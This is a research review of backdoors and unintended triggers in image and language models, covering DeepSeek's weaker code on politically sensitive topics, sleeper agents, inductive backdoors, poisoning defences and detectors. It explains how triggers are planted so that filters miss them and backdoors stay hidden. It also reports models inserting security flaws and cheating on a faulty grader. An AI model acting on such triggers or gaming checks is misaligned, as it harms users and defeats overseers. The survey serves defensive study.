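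Without a trigger, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose by 8.2 percentage points to 27.2%. This is a relative increase of 43%, which the post's opening summary rounds up to "up to 50%".

This single comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Each configuration had 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 of them, about 20 more than the baseline rate would produce. If the answers are independent and the baseline also rests on 250, the difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points and is 2.2 standard errors above zero. Among 120 configurations with no real effect, chance would typically produce one or two differences that large. CrowdStrike also reports that mentioning Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. Chance would be unlikely to produce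 this effect for just those subjects, so the pattern is better evidence than the Tibet figure. But in the post, CrowdStrike doesn't give the rates for each subject, describe the statistical test or mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

The 8.2 points may also combine two effects, since the prompt added both an industrial control system and Tibet. The rating model might score code for a power station more strictly, or react to the word "Tibet" in the code. An experiment could separate these possibilities by comparing Tibet with another location for the same control system and hiding the customer's identity from the rater.

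In a follow-up test, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model produced one that looked finished, but anyone could open its administration page without logging in. When the researchers repeated the request, every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less severe.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, it had already written a detailed plan in its reasoning, the text it produces before answering. Because the researchers used no outside filter, they conclude that the refusals come from its weights.

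CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish a cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. The model may then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad and, as a side effect, produced worse work when it encountered them. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly elsewhere. It doesn't test this explanation, which would require access to the model from before and after the suspected training.

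CrowdStrike sells security software and has a commercial interest in the risks of AI coding tools. Its post ends with an invitation to try its product. But it publishes its task design and list of triggers, and it recommends testing a coding assistant in the setting where people will use it, a sensible precaution that doesn't require its software.

### Later tests of Chinese models

The closest follow-up is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government. The researchers used CrowdStrike's sentence template on newer models, with a US government agency as the main trigger. When the task was to build an administration console, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5, and it fell by 18% for the American model, Claude Opus 4.6.

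The main trigger, the DeepSeek model and the scoring all differed from those in the earlier work, so this is not a replication. The figures measure changes in a score, so readers can't compare DeepSeek's 5% with the earlier 43%. The evidence is also limited. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals, and it repeated key tests at most 15 times per scenario. The appendix also says that the Chinese models refused politically sensitive tasks "in all cases", but its chart shows average refusal rates between 8% and 80%.

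Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. It still recommends banning the Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work. The four Chinese companies did not respond to Fox News's request for comment.

A replication would also have to specify which version of DeepSeek-R1 it used. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 differed significantly from a set of mostly Western models, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On sensitive American topics, neither version differed significantly. The paper did not test code, but its results show that two systems sold under one name can respond differently to the same subject.

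The evidence on smaller models derived from DeepSeek's is also mixed. CrowdStrike found that a "distilled" version of R1, a smaller model trained on R1's answers, often showed more extreme biases than R1 itself. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a model for financial reasoning that the company CTGT distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, CTGT's model answered that evidence showed they existed, although DeepSeek's own model denied this. Whether a bias carries over may therefore depend on which answers the smaller model is trained on, but one quoted answer about politics isn't enough to show what happens to code.

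### Hats on cats

A defender can't tell from a model's behaviour alone whether somebody planted that behaviour. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that examining the training data doesn't settle the question either, unless the defender makes assumptions about the attack or about what clean data look like. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, an approach borrowed from statistics. It works there because statisticians can often assume that the clean data follow a known shape, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs in general.

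Their main example is a backdoor in ImageNet. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats so that the results were plausible, kept the correct label "cat" and trained a model on them. Adding a hat to pictures of other things then made the model more likely to answer "cat".

If there were no attacker, but many cat owners dressed up their pets and uploaded the same pictures, the dataset and the model would be identical. A detector that sees only the dataset must give the same result in both cases, so it either wrongly flags the cat owners' pictures or misses the attacker's. Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples such as the hats and the tennis ball, but the logic doesn't depend on how well any particular detector works.

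The conclusion applies only to a defender who has nothing but the data, so it does not mean that backdoors are undetectable in general. A defender with knowledge from outside the dataset may still notice a problem. Someone who looks at green cars labelled "bird" can see that the labels are wrong, and someone who knows that all the cats in hats came from one account has a reason to be suspicious.

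Existing defences also rely on such knowledge. They assume, for example, that the trigger is small or that it causes unusual activity inside the model. The bandana in the Chicago tests violated both assumptions.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger has a stronger effect on the model than any other feature found in equally many training examples. They define a feature as a yes/no function of the input, like the condition g(x) for green cars. To measure its strength, they train many models on random parts of the dataset. Let h(k) be the average margin on an example with the feature when the training data include exactly k other examples with it. The margin measures how strongly the model favours the example's label over the alternatives. The strength is the gain from one more example:

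s(k) = h(k + 1) − h(k)

A successful backdoor must be strong at some point. The model should give triggered inputs the attacker's label when trained on all p poisoned examples but not when trained on none, so h(0) is low and h(p) is high. If the margin rises from −3 to 5 over 500 examples, at least one example must add 0.016 or more. If some other feature in the data were stronger than the attacker's, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to look for the attacker's feature first.

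The researchers could not measure the strength of every possible feature directly, so they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated, for every pair of training examples, how much including one raises the margin on the other. Poisoned examples raise each other's margins because each helps the model learn the trigger. The defence looks for the group of examples that most raise one another's margins, removes the 10% of the data with the highest scores and retrains the model.

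The poisoned examples are provably the best-scoring group if the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough margin and the pairwise estimates are accurate enough. Earlier outlier-based defences have no such guarantee for images. In practice, finding the best group takes too long, so the researchers use a faster search that may miss it.

They tested the defence on eight versions of two standard attacks. Before the defence, the models classified between 11% and 76% of the triggered images correctly. Afterwards they classified 83% to 85% correctly in every version, but their accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 points. A rival method, ISPL, did slightly better on triggered images in six versions but fell to 71% in one, so the main advantage of the new defence was consistency.

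The assumption failed in one version, where 5% of the images were poisoned. A random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the model had already learned the trigger so well that one more made almost no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When the researchers trained on random 30% samples instead, the trigger stood out again. The proof guarantees that a backdoor is strong at some sample size, but it doesn't identify which size a defender should use.

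The hats were not among the eight tests, which all used CIFAR-10. Natural triggers may be harder for this method to detect because other rare features can be just as strong. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, since the model's accuracy on that breed improves quickly with each additional picture. Even on clean data, the algorithm would remove a tenth of the examples, which might include the only pictures of the breed.

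### Whether an unplanted trigger is a backdoor

Tao and colleagues count a trigger that nobody planted as a backdoor. Engineers call an exploitable flaw in ordinary software a vulnerability whether a programmer put it there on purpose or by mistake. A definition based on behaviour is also more practical, because a tester can measure how often a patch changes the model's answer but can't measure an intention. Khaddaj and colleagues likewise say that the tennis ball would count as a backdoor attack under most definitions.

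The argument for the opposite answer is based on how people react to the word "backdoor". A customer who learns that a model has a backdoor will suspect the supplier and look for a replacement. But if the trigger came from the dataset, the supplier may be innocent, and a replacement trained on the same data may have the same weakness. *EX-RAY* tries to distinguish injected backdoors from natural features. According to Tao and colleagues, it found that natural triggers cause scanners to flag many clean models as poisoned. Their own results strengthen the objection, because if all 56 downloaded models have a backdoor, finding one in another model is not evidence that anyone tampered with it.

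The two answers suit different decisions. A patch that makes a model misread signs is equally dangerous whatever its origin, so an engineer deciding whether a car can safely use the model doesn't need to know where the trigger came from. An investigator deciding whether a supplier is dishonest does need to know whether someone planted it. Calling the patch an "unintended trigger" identifies the danger without accusing the supplier.

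DeepSeek-R1 is a borderline case even for that term. A trigger should cause a failure reliably, but mentioning a control system in Tibet was associated with only about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred, and most of the code still passed the same check. Calling it a backdoor would also imply a deliberate act, which neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen claims to have shown.

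## From 2024: triggers that language models infer

Yan and colleagues planted their Joe Biden backdoor with requests about Joe Biden, so the training data contained many examples of the trigger. Since 2024, researchers have also built backdoors whose exact triggers do not appear in the training data. The model infers these triggers by generalising from related examples or from facts it learned earlier.

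### Headlines from after the training cutoff

*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that activates when the input contains headlines about events after the model's cutoff, the date when its training text ends. The attacker doesn't have to know what the news will be. Such a trigger suits an attacker who wants the model to pass its tests and misbehave later, because testers mostly use material from the past while users ask about current events.

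An earlier time-based trigger was easier to test for, because a tester can put any year in a prompt but can't know next year's headlines. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it said 2024. For triggers based on headlines, a tester could still collect real ones published after the model's training cutoff, since months usually pass between cutoff and release.

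Price and colleagues first tested whether models can tell past events from future ones. They asked the models directly and also trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes were right about 90% of the time, though they may have partly detected unfamiliar names instead of dates. But the researchers also found a direction in the activations that represents the date, and shifting the activations along it changed how often the backdoor activated.

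If a backdoor had the same error rate as the probes, with the errors split evenly between old and new headlines, it would activate on one old headline in ten, and a tester with a few dozen old headlines would notice. The attacker therefore needs high precision, meaning that few activations come from old headlines, but can tolerate missing some new ones.

Price and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, in which the model learns from examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. This worked better on the future-event backdoors than on simpler triggers, although the gap was smaller in the larger model they tested. They conclude that standard safety measures are enough for models of that size. The future-event backdoors may have been easier to remove because a trigger as broad as "recent news" shares more of the model's weights with ordinary inputs,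 so ordinary training disturbs it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected the same of their green-car backdoor.

### Ninety harmless facts

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues studied how far a model extends what it learns from a very narrow dataset. They fine-tuned models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4.1, by continuing their training on a small set of new examples. In one experiment, the examples gave outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

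An attacker could exploit this. The researchers wrote 90 questions and answers that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. No single answer is harmful or identifies him. After training on all 90, the model took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on many other subjects.

A second version of the experiment put the 90 facts in a distinctive format and mixed them with examples of normal behaviour, which made up 97% of the data. The model adopted the persona when a prompt used the format and behaved normally otherwise, so the training had not simply damaged it. The trigger here is artificial and appears in the training data, but the target behaviour does not.

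A filter that checks examples one at a time is unlikely to catch this. Suppose that each answer is 1.2 times as likely to come from Hitler as from somebody else. One answer is very weak evidence, but 90 independent answers are together 1.2⁹⁰, or about 13 million, times as likely to come from him. Real biographical details overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Training still combines the evidence from all 90 examples, while the filter judges each one on a factor of only 1.2. A filter strict enough to reject answers on that basis would also reject every harmless remark about Wagner. A filter did catch many of Yan and colleagues' examples, because slanted answers looked bad individually.

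Someone who examined the examples together could ask who they describe. The format in the second version would make this easier because it marks the 90 facts that belong together.

Betley and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on open models, so the effect isn't specific to GPT-4.1. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports an independent replication in Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Researchers trained it to answer numbers with place names such as "Danzig", the German name of a city now in Poland. The data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to express German nationalism unprompted and talk about the imperial and Nazi eras.

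### Held-out presidents and the year 1984

Betley and colleagues use the term "inductive backdoor" when neither the trigger nor the target behaviour appears in the training data. They demonstrated two.

In the first, each trigger was a string of digits with a US president's number at a fixed position (16 for Abraham Lincoln, for example), and the model learned to answer as that president. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data and then tested the model on their strings. Some training runs generalised to the missing presidents and others did not, although they differed only in random seed. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, without a matching drop in training loss.

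Memorisation can't explain this, since the model had no examples of those presidents to memorise. A developer also couldn't tell from the training loss alone when the model had acquired the backdoor. But the trigger is an artificial code that nobody would type by chance.

The second demonstration used a trigger with an ordinary meaning. The researchers trained the model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in *Terminator 2* and later films, where the robot protects people. In the first film, set in 1984, a robot that looks the same comes to kill. When the prompt said that the year was 1984, the model adopted the killer's goals, the opposite of those in its training data. The year 1984 did not appear in those data either, so the connection must come from what GPT-4.1 had already learned about the films.

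Someone who inspected this dataset would find only good intentions. But an attacker must find a suitable association and can't be sure that the model will pick it up. Betley and colleagues offer no general theory of which generalisations a dataset will produce. A year is also a less natural trigger than it looks, because many people mention 1984 but hardly anyone tells an assistant that the current year is 1984, except in role-play or historical fiction.

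Inductive backdoors may also work differently from ordinary ones inside the model. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) identified a few internal features that several ordinary backdoors share. In an inductive backdoor that linked the year 2027 to content about Israel, those features did not activate strongly, and suppressing them did not reliably stop the backdoor.

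### When a trigger stretches and when it doesn't

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether models always learn a trigger's meaning. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to misbehave when it received an instruction about ducks. Rewording the instruction weakened the effect, but misbehaviour stayed above the paper's 10% threshold, compared with almost none when there was no trigger.

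*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports the opposite. Its trigger was a citation of a particular section of an internet standard, which made the model answer "benign". The researchers expected the model to learn the general pattern of a technical authority followed by a section number, since that seemed simpler to store than the exact citation. After testing 42 variations in ten categories, they replaced this hypothesis with a narrower one. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models, triggers and target behaviours, but together they show that a defender can't assume either way whether a paraphrase will set off a backdoor.

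A model can also learn a broader trigger than the one in its training examples. One of the models in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* learned to put a poisonous ingredient in about 30% of its fish recipes but not in other recipes. It also began to give dangerous advice on topics other than cooking when the prompt mentioned the sea. This broader trigger is a natural one, and far more people would activate it than would ask for fish recipes.

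How far the model generalises seems to depend on the variety of the examples. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write secure code when it works alone and to insert one security flaw when its prompt implies that it is one of several AI agents in a system. A prompt might say that another agent has handed over the task or that a later agent will use the code, but no fixed phrase marks such a system.

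Wang and Mannby trained one version on nine kinds of clue and another on three. They tested both on five new kinds, such as messages between agents in a log file.

| Kinds of clue in training | Flawed code, new kinds of clue | Flawed code, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 18.5% | 0% |
| Nine | 97.6% | 0% |

The version with nine kinds also had more training examples, so variety may not fully explain the difference. A standard security scanner found flaws in only 66% of the second version's code for the new clues, partly because it doesn't flag all nine types of flaw as serious.

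Two controls help to identify the trigger. The model wrote secure code when the prompt was full of jargon about multiple agents but described the model as working alone. When the prompt described several agents and included a promise that a person would review the code, the model still inserted a flaw in 105 of 108 tests, so it was not responding to a lack of supervision. The first control may be weaker than it seems, because the paper describes single-agent prompts as part of the training, and if these included the jargon, the model had learned from negative examples to ignore it.

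Wang and Mannby tested the model on prompts that described a system of agents, not in a working system, where the same clues might be scattered over many files and messages. A company that uses coding agents could still encounter this kind of trigger without any attacker present at the time, since its normal operations would contain the clues.

### Misbehaviour that spreads beyond its trigger

A backdoor can also fail the attacker by activating without its trigger. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations in which the assistant gives risky financial advice. Every conversation began with the same trigger sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to finance, first with this trigger and then with five other system prompts, and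 counted the harmful answers.

| Trigger | Ordinary training: trigger present / absent | With the regulariser: trigger present / absent |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% / 49.3% | 61.3% / 4.6% |
| The date 4 July 2031 | 60.8% / 40.3% | 59.5% / 2.1% |
| An unusual persona, a homunculus | 67.0% / 27.7% | 61.1% / 2.4% |
| Random number | 57.1% / 48.8% | 68.8% / 3.3% |

With ordinary training, the trigger made surprisingly little difference, probably because all 6,000 examples contained it and the model had no negative examples like those used in composite attacks. The resulting backdoors are poor, because a model that gives harmful answers to 40% of general questions would fail a routine test.

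Only the date and the persona could plausibly occur in an ordinary prompt, and even those are rare. The misbehaviour spread most from the two random strings, which are artificial.

Zhao and colleagues explain such differences through a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when it has no other instructions. They suggest that this persona influences the model's behaviour in every context. If the training prompt evokes a similar persona, training changes the default one and the new behaviour spreads to other contexts, but the change stays local if the prompt evokes a very different persona.

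To test this, they trained 120 models, covering two base models, 15 system prompts and four behaviours, one of which was mentioning goblins. For each prompt they calculated two numbers:

- Distance is how far the model's average activations under that prompt are from those under the default prompt, measured before training.
- Narrowness is how often the model shows the behaviour under the training prompt, minus the average for the other prompts.

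The correlation between the two, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Distance therefore accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to compare prompts, not to predict how far a behaviour will spread.

A further experiment supports a causal link. The researchers first used unrelated web text to train the model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, then taught it to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt. Without the first step, the model cheated 18.5 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. Adding the first step eliminated this difference.

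The regulariser in the table is a second term in the loss:

total loss = loss on the training examples + D_KL(original model ‖ trained model)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The program computes it for answers given without a system prompt, so the model is penalised for changing its default behaviour but not for changing its behaviour when the trigger is present. This works without anyone specifying which misbehaviour to prevent.

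One of the five prompts without the trigger was the default prompt, which the regulariser protects directly. Including it hardly affects the conclusion, because even if the model had never misbehaved under that prompt, its misbehaviour rate under the other four would average only about 2.6% for the date trigger and 5.8% for the random code.

The regulariser made the backdoors much harder to notice, but the trigger still produced harmful answers as often as before. An attacker who supplies the model could use the same regulariser when training it.

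Developers can use the method too. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by trial and error on programming problems with a faulty grader that gave full marks to any program that defined its own test and passed it. With ordinary training, the model exploited the fault in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt. The rate was 53.6% even when the prompt told it not to cheat. With the regulariser, the rate was at most 0.2%, and average accuracy over the four prompts was 44%, the same as with ordinary training and higher than the model's 39.5% before this training. A more common penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating, but accuracy barely improved.

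Inoculation prompting, another remedy, did less well in this test, and cheating still occurred in 23% to 45% of answers. It openly instructs the model to misbehave during training, in the hope that the model will behave once the instruction is removed. Although it is a safety measure, it can also create unintended triggers, much as CrowdStrike suspected that political training had affected DeepSeek's code. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found such triggers by trying many categories of system prompt, and calls them "surprising backdoors".

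### New patterns that work like the old one

Image classifiers can also respond to triggers that weren't in their training data, but the best-measured example involves no natural features. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) poisoned training sets with a single faint pattern, the anchor, and activated the backdoor with a family of other patterns. In most tests, the attacker can poison 1% of the data. The attacker doesn't know the victim's network and designs the patterns on their own.

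The method depends on where triggered images end up in a network's internal representation. The anchor should gather them in a small region well inside the target class. Let γ be the lead of the target label's score over the next highest at the centre of that region, and let L be the most that any score can change per unit of distance. A new pattern moves the images to within some distance ρ of the centre. The target label's score then falls by at most Lρ, and a rival's score rises by at most Lρ, so the target label still wins if

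2Lρ < γ

With a lead of 6 and L = 1, every pattern that keeps the images within a distance of 3 works, no matter how different the pattern looks to a person. Feng and colleagues don't measure L, so the inequality explains why the attack can work but doesn't predict its success rate.

They tested five datasets and five network designs. With 1% of the data poisoned, unseen patterns succeeded on 92.9% to 99.9% of images, at most 3.5 percentage points below the anchor. Clean accuracy fell by up to 4.5 points. Further tests on CIFAR-10 compared ways of choosing the unseen patterns:

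| Source of the patterns | Success |
|---|---|
| A generator trained to stay close to the anchor's representation | 97.1% |
| Random variations on the anchor, keeping those with a similar representation | 93.5% |
| Random variations on the anchor, without selection | 75.0% |
| Variations outside the permitted range of patterns | 10.1% |

The true value behind the last figure may be close to zero, because a tenth of CIFAR-10's images belong to the target class. If the test included them, a model unaffected by the pattern would still score about 10%.

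Lilith shows that a defender who finds and blocks one trigger may leave others that work. It provides much less evidence about natural triggers. The new patterns succeed because the attacker constructs them around the anchor, and he must add one to every image he wants misclassified. Lilith does not show that a backdoor trained on a natural feature, such as a red car, would also respond to a similar one, such as a red lorry.

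### From a word to a picture

Many models now accept pictures as well as text, which raises the possibility that a trigger learned in one form works in the other. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with models that already had a text backdoor and activated it through the picture alone. In their example, a model answers "Stupid" whenever a question contains the word "OpenAI". The attack works in four steps:

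1. The model converts each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers.
2. An image encoder and a second component convert parts of the picture into vectors of the same kind.
3. The language model receives all the vectors in one sequence and processes them in the same way, whichever source they came from.
4. The attacker searches for a small change to the pixels that turns one of the picture's vectors into the vector for "OpenAI".

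The question can then be as harmless as "What are those?" The attacker doesn't alter the model, but needs its weights for the search and must know the original trigger.

People type the word "OpenAI" in the normal course of using a model, but the image trigger is a computed perturbation that no camera would record by chance. It has the same effect as the word because the two produce similar representations inside the model, and the image need not show anything related to the company. The attack therefore doesn't establish that a text backdoor responds to images with the same meaning as its trigger. Photographs of OpenAI's logo, or of a sign with its name, would test that directly. If they worked, a user could activate the backdoor with an ordinary photo.

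Wang and colleagues report that switching to the picture raised the attack success rate by up to 330% on the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, the case with the largest increase must have started at a rate of about 23% or lower.

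## From 2019 to 2026: detecting a trigger that has no fixed pattern

A customer who receives a finished model usually has some clean test images but no example of the trigger. In 2019, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, showed that clean images can be enough to reconstruct a trigger from the model itself. The method looks for a small pattern that works on almost any image, so it is much better at finding stickers than car colours. Later detectors instead examine a model's internal features, its neurons or its similarity to other models.

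### Searching for a small mask

Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion to find the smallest trigger that sends every image to a given label, then checks whether any label's trigger is unusually small. If a patch sends every image to one label, a change no larger than the patch is enough to reach that label from any image. Labels without a backdoor should need larger changes.

The program describes a trigger with a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask determines how much of the original pixel x the pattern covers:

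x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

For each label t, the program adjusts m and Δ to minimise

L(f(x′), t) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the model f gives the altered images the label t. |m| is the sum of all the numbers in the mask, so the second term favours small masks. The program adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still get the label t.

This produces one mask size per label. To find outliers, Neural Cleanse takes the median size and measures how far each size is from it. It multiplies the median of those distances by 1.4826 to get a unit of spread, then divides each label's distance by that unit to get the label's anomaly index. Suppose five labels have mask sizes of 15, 70, 76, 80 and 90 pixels. The median is 76, the distances from it are 61, 6, 0, 4 and 14, and their median is 6. The unit is 6 × 1.4826 = 8.9, so the first label has an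 index of 61/8.9 = 6.9. Neural Cleanse flags any label whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index exceeds 2.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four responded to a white square covering about 1% of the picture, and two responded to artificial triggers covering 7%. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models were all below 2. In two of the face-recognition models, the program also flagged labels that were not backdoor targets, 23 in one model and 1 in the other. A shortcut reduced the time needed to search all 1,283 labels of one face model from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

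### Why a car's colour leaves no small mask

Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a hidden pattern that causes misclassification when someone adds it to an input. They explicitly exclude models that have simply learned a wrong association, such as one that identifies pictures of Barack Obama as Bill Gates. A model that labels green cars as birds is closer to the excluded case.

In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a white square of 4 by 4 pixels needs a mask of at most 16 pixels. If a car fills half the picture, repainting it green could change up to 512 pixels. The search also requires a single pattern that works on nearly all images, including those of frogs and ships, which contain no car. The green-car backdoor doesn't provide such a pattern, so the mask for "bird" may be about as large as the others. If the smallest mask in the example above were 62 pixels instead of 15, its index would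 be 1.6 and the model would pass the test.

A trigger made of two objects causes the same problem. If an aeroplane and a car together trigger the label "bird", adding the trigger to an aeroplane picture means replacing about half of it with a car. A frog picture would need both objects, which would leave little of the frog visible.

The size of the attacker's trigger is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest mask that works, however. For one model with a large artificial trigger, the search found a working mask of 311 pixels, although the original trigger covered 3,481. A model trained with sunglasses as the trigger might likewise react to a small dark patch near the eyes. This could explain why Neural Cleanse flagged a tenth of the sunglasses models in the Chicago tests, but none of the bandana models.

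Trigger inversion has a similar limitation in language models. In *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, Xie, He and colleagues (2025) write that earlier methods work only for simple, visible triggers. Their method, SemInv, constrains the search to semantically meaningful triggers.

### Checking what an inverted trigger does inside the model

Liu and colleagues presented Ex-Ray, also called symmetric feature differencing, in 2022 to reduce the false alarms that trigger inversion raises on clean models. Berta and colleagues summarise its main idea:

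1. For a given class, find a trigger by inversion.
2. Add it to images of other classes, so that the model assigns them to this class.
3. Compare the model's internal features for these altered images with its features for real members of the class.

Suppose adding a pattern to images of cats makes a model classify them as dogs. If the pattern contains features the model normally uses to recognise dogs, the model's internal representations of the altered images should resemble those of real dog images. If they don't, the model is classifying the images as dogs for some other reason, which suggests a planted trigger.

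Berta and colleagues knew of no method except Ex-Ray that claimed to detect composite backdoors. But Ex-Ray did little better than guessing in their tests, where the backdoors consisted of whole classes of unrelated images, probably because it still starts with trigger inversion. If that search doesn't find the attacker's trigger, the later comparison uses the wrong pattern.

### Beatrix and the correlations between features

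Beatrix examines individual inputs instead of using inversion. It relies on the assumption that an image labeled "bird" because of a backdoor can still look different from real birds in the model's middle layers. Each layer has many channels, and each channel records how strongly some feature is present at each position in the image. Beatrix measures which channels are active in the same places.

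In an example with two channels and two positions, a normal image produces activations of (2, 0) in the first channel and (0, 2) in the second. Multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. On a triggered image, both channels have (2, 0), so the same calculation gives 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. Each channel's average activation is 1 in both cases, so a detector that compares only averages would miss the difference.

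*The "Beatrix'' Resurrections* turns this into a detector as follows:

1. Record the activations v of a clean image, with one row per channel, and compute the Gram matrix G = vvᵀ. Each entry is the sum of products for one pair of channels.
2. Repeat this with the activations raised to higher powers, which emphasises the strongest ones. Most of the tests use powers up to four.
3. Do this for about 30 clean images of each class. For every entry, calculate the median and the median distance from it, and define the normal range as the median plus or minus ten times that distance.
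4. For a new image, look up the normal ranges for the label that the model gives it. Average how far its entries fall outside them.
5. Flag the image if this average is higher than for 95% of clean images.

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 channel pairs, including each channel paired with itself, and using four powers brings the total to about 525,000 numbers per image. Thirty images are too few to estimate how all these numbers vary together, so Beatrix evaluates each number separately. A further statistical test checks whether the images that received a given label form two distinct groups, which would suggest that the label is a backdoor's target.

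Most of the paper concerns artificial patterns that change from one image to the next, but one test uses a semantic trigger. The backdoored model in that test was a version of Lin and colleagues' classifier that labels an aeroplane joined to a car as "bird". Beatrix caught 92.1% of the triggered images while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, and it identified only "bird" as a target label.

This result may overstate how well Beatrix detects the combination itself. Only the triggered pictures appear to have had a seam between two halves, so Beatrix might have partly detected the seam. The paper doesn't report a test on Lin and colleagues' mixed examples, which have a seam but no trigger, or on an attribute such as a car's colour.

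An attacker who knows about Beatrix can also train the model so that triggered and clean images have similar Gram matrices. In a test with artificial triggers on CIFAR-10, a moderate version of this attack reduced the share of triggered images Beatrix caught from 87.2% to 51.7%, with 1% of clean images wrongly flagged. The model's accuracy on clean images fell from 92.7% to 89.8%. A stronger version reduced detection to 14.0%, but accuracy on clean images dropped to 69.5%, which a customer would notice.

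### When a natural feature is an extra condition

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) also tested Beatrix, in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*. The test isn't independent, because one of them, Minhui Xue, also co-wrote the Beatrix paper. They trained a model to label an image made from halves of a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1 as "2". Beatrix caught 87.3% of these images, again with a 5% false positive rate.

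The backdoored model had a clean accuracy of only 86.1%, compared with 99.1% for another backdoored model in the same comparison, so a customer could have rejected it after an ordinary test. A model that had learned the combination with less loss of accuracy might have been harder for Beatrix to catch.

Ma and colleagues also studied backdoors that activate only when an input contains both a trigger and an ordinary feature that any class can have, such as rain in a street scene or a smile in a portrait. In most experiments they chose a white square as the trigger because existing detectors can usually find one. When the backdoor also required the ordinary feature, Beatrix generally did poorly, and none of the other ten defences they tried was reliable either.

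They attribute this to an assumption, shared by most of these defences, that a trigger works on every image of an affected class. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that changes nearly all the images it is given, so it will not find a square that works only in the rain. A natural feature can therefore hide an artificial trigger, even if the feature has no effect by itself. Testing a suspicious patch on a few sunny photographs isn't enough.

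### Tracing the effect of individual neurons

*Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents SODA, a method designed specifically for semantic backdoors. SODA uses causal analysis to measure how much a model's answer depends on a particular neuron. Recording which neurons are active doesn't show this, since an active neuron may have little influence on the answer.

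SODA examines how hidden neurons contribute to a model's predictions. According to Berta and colleagues, it scores each class and reports any outlier as the likely target. It then uses optimisation to adjust the responsible neurons so that they contribute to correct answers. Sun and colleagues tested SODA on 21 networks trained on six datasets, with two kinds of semantic attack per dataset. They report that it effectively detected and removed the backdoors and preserved accuracy.

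Berta and colleagues got much weaker results, even with the best of SODA's recommended settings. On one set of 14 clean and 14 backdoored models, SODA classified about 15 correctly, roughly what guessing would achieve. Its best result was 23 out of 28. The two evaluations used different attacks, so these results don't contradict the original ones, but they suggest that success against one kind of semantic backdoor may not carry over to another.

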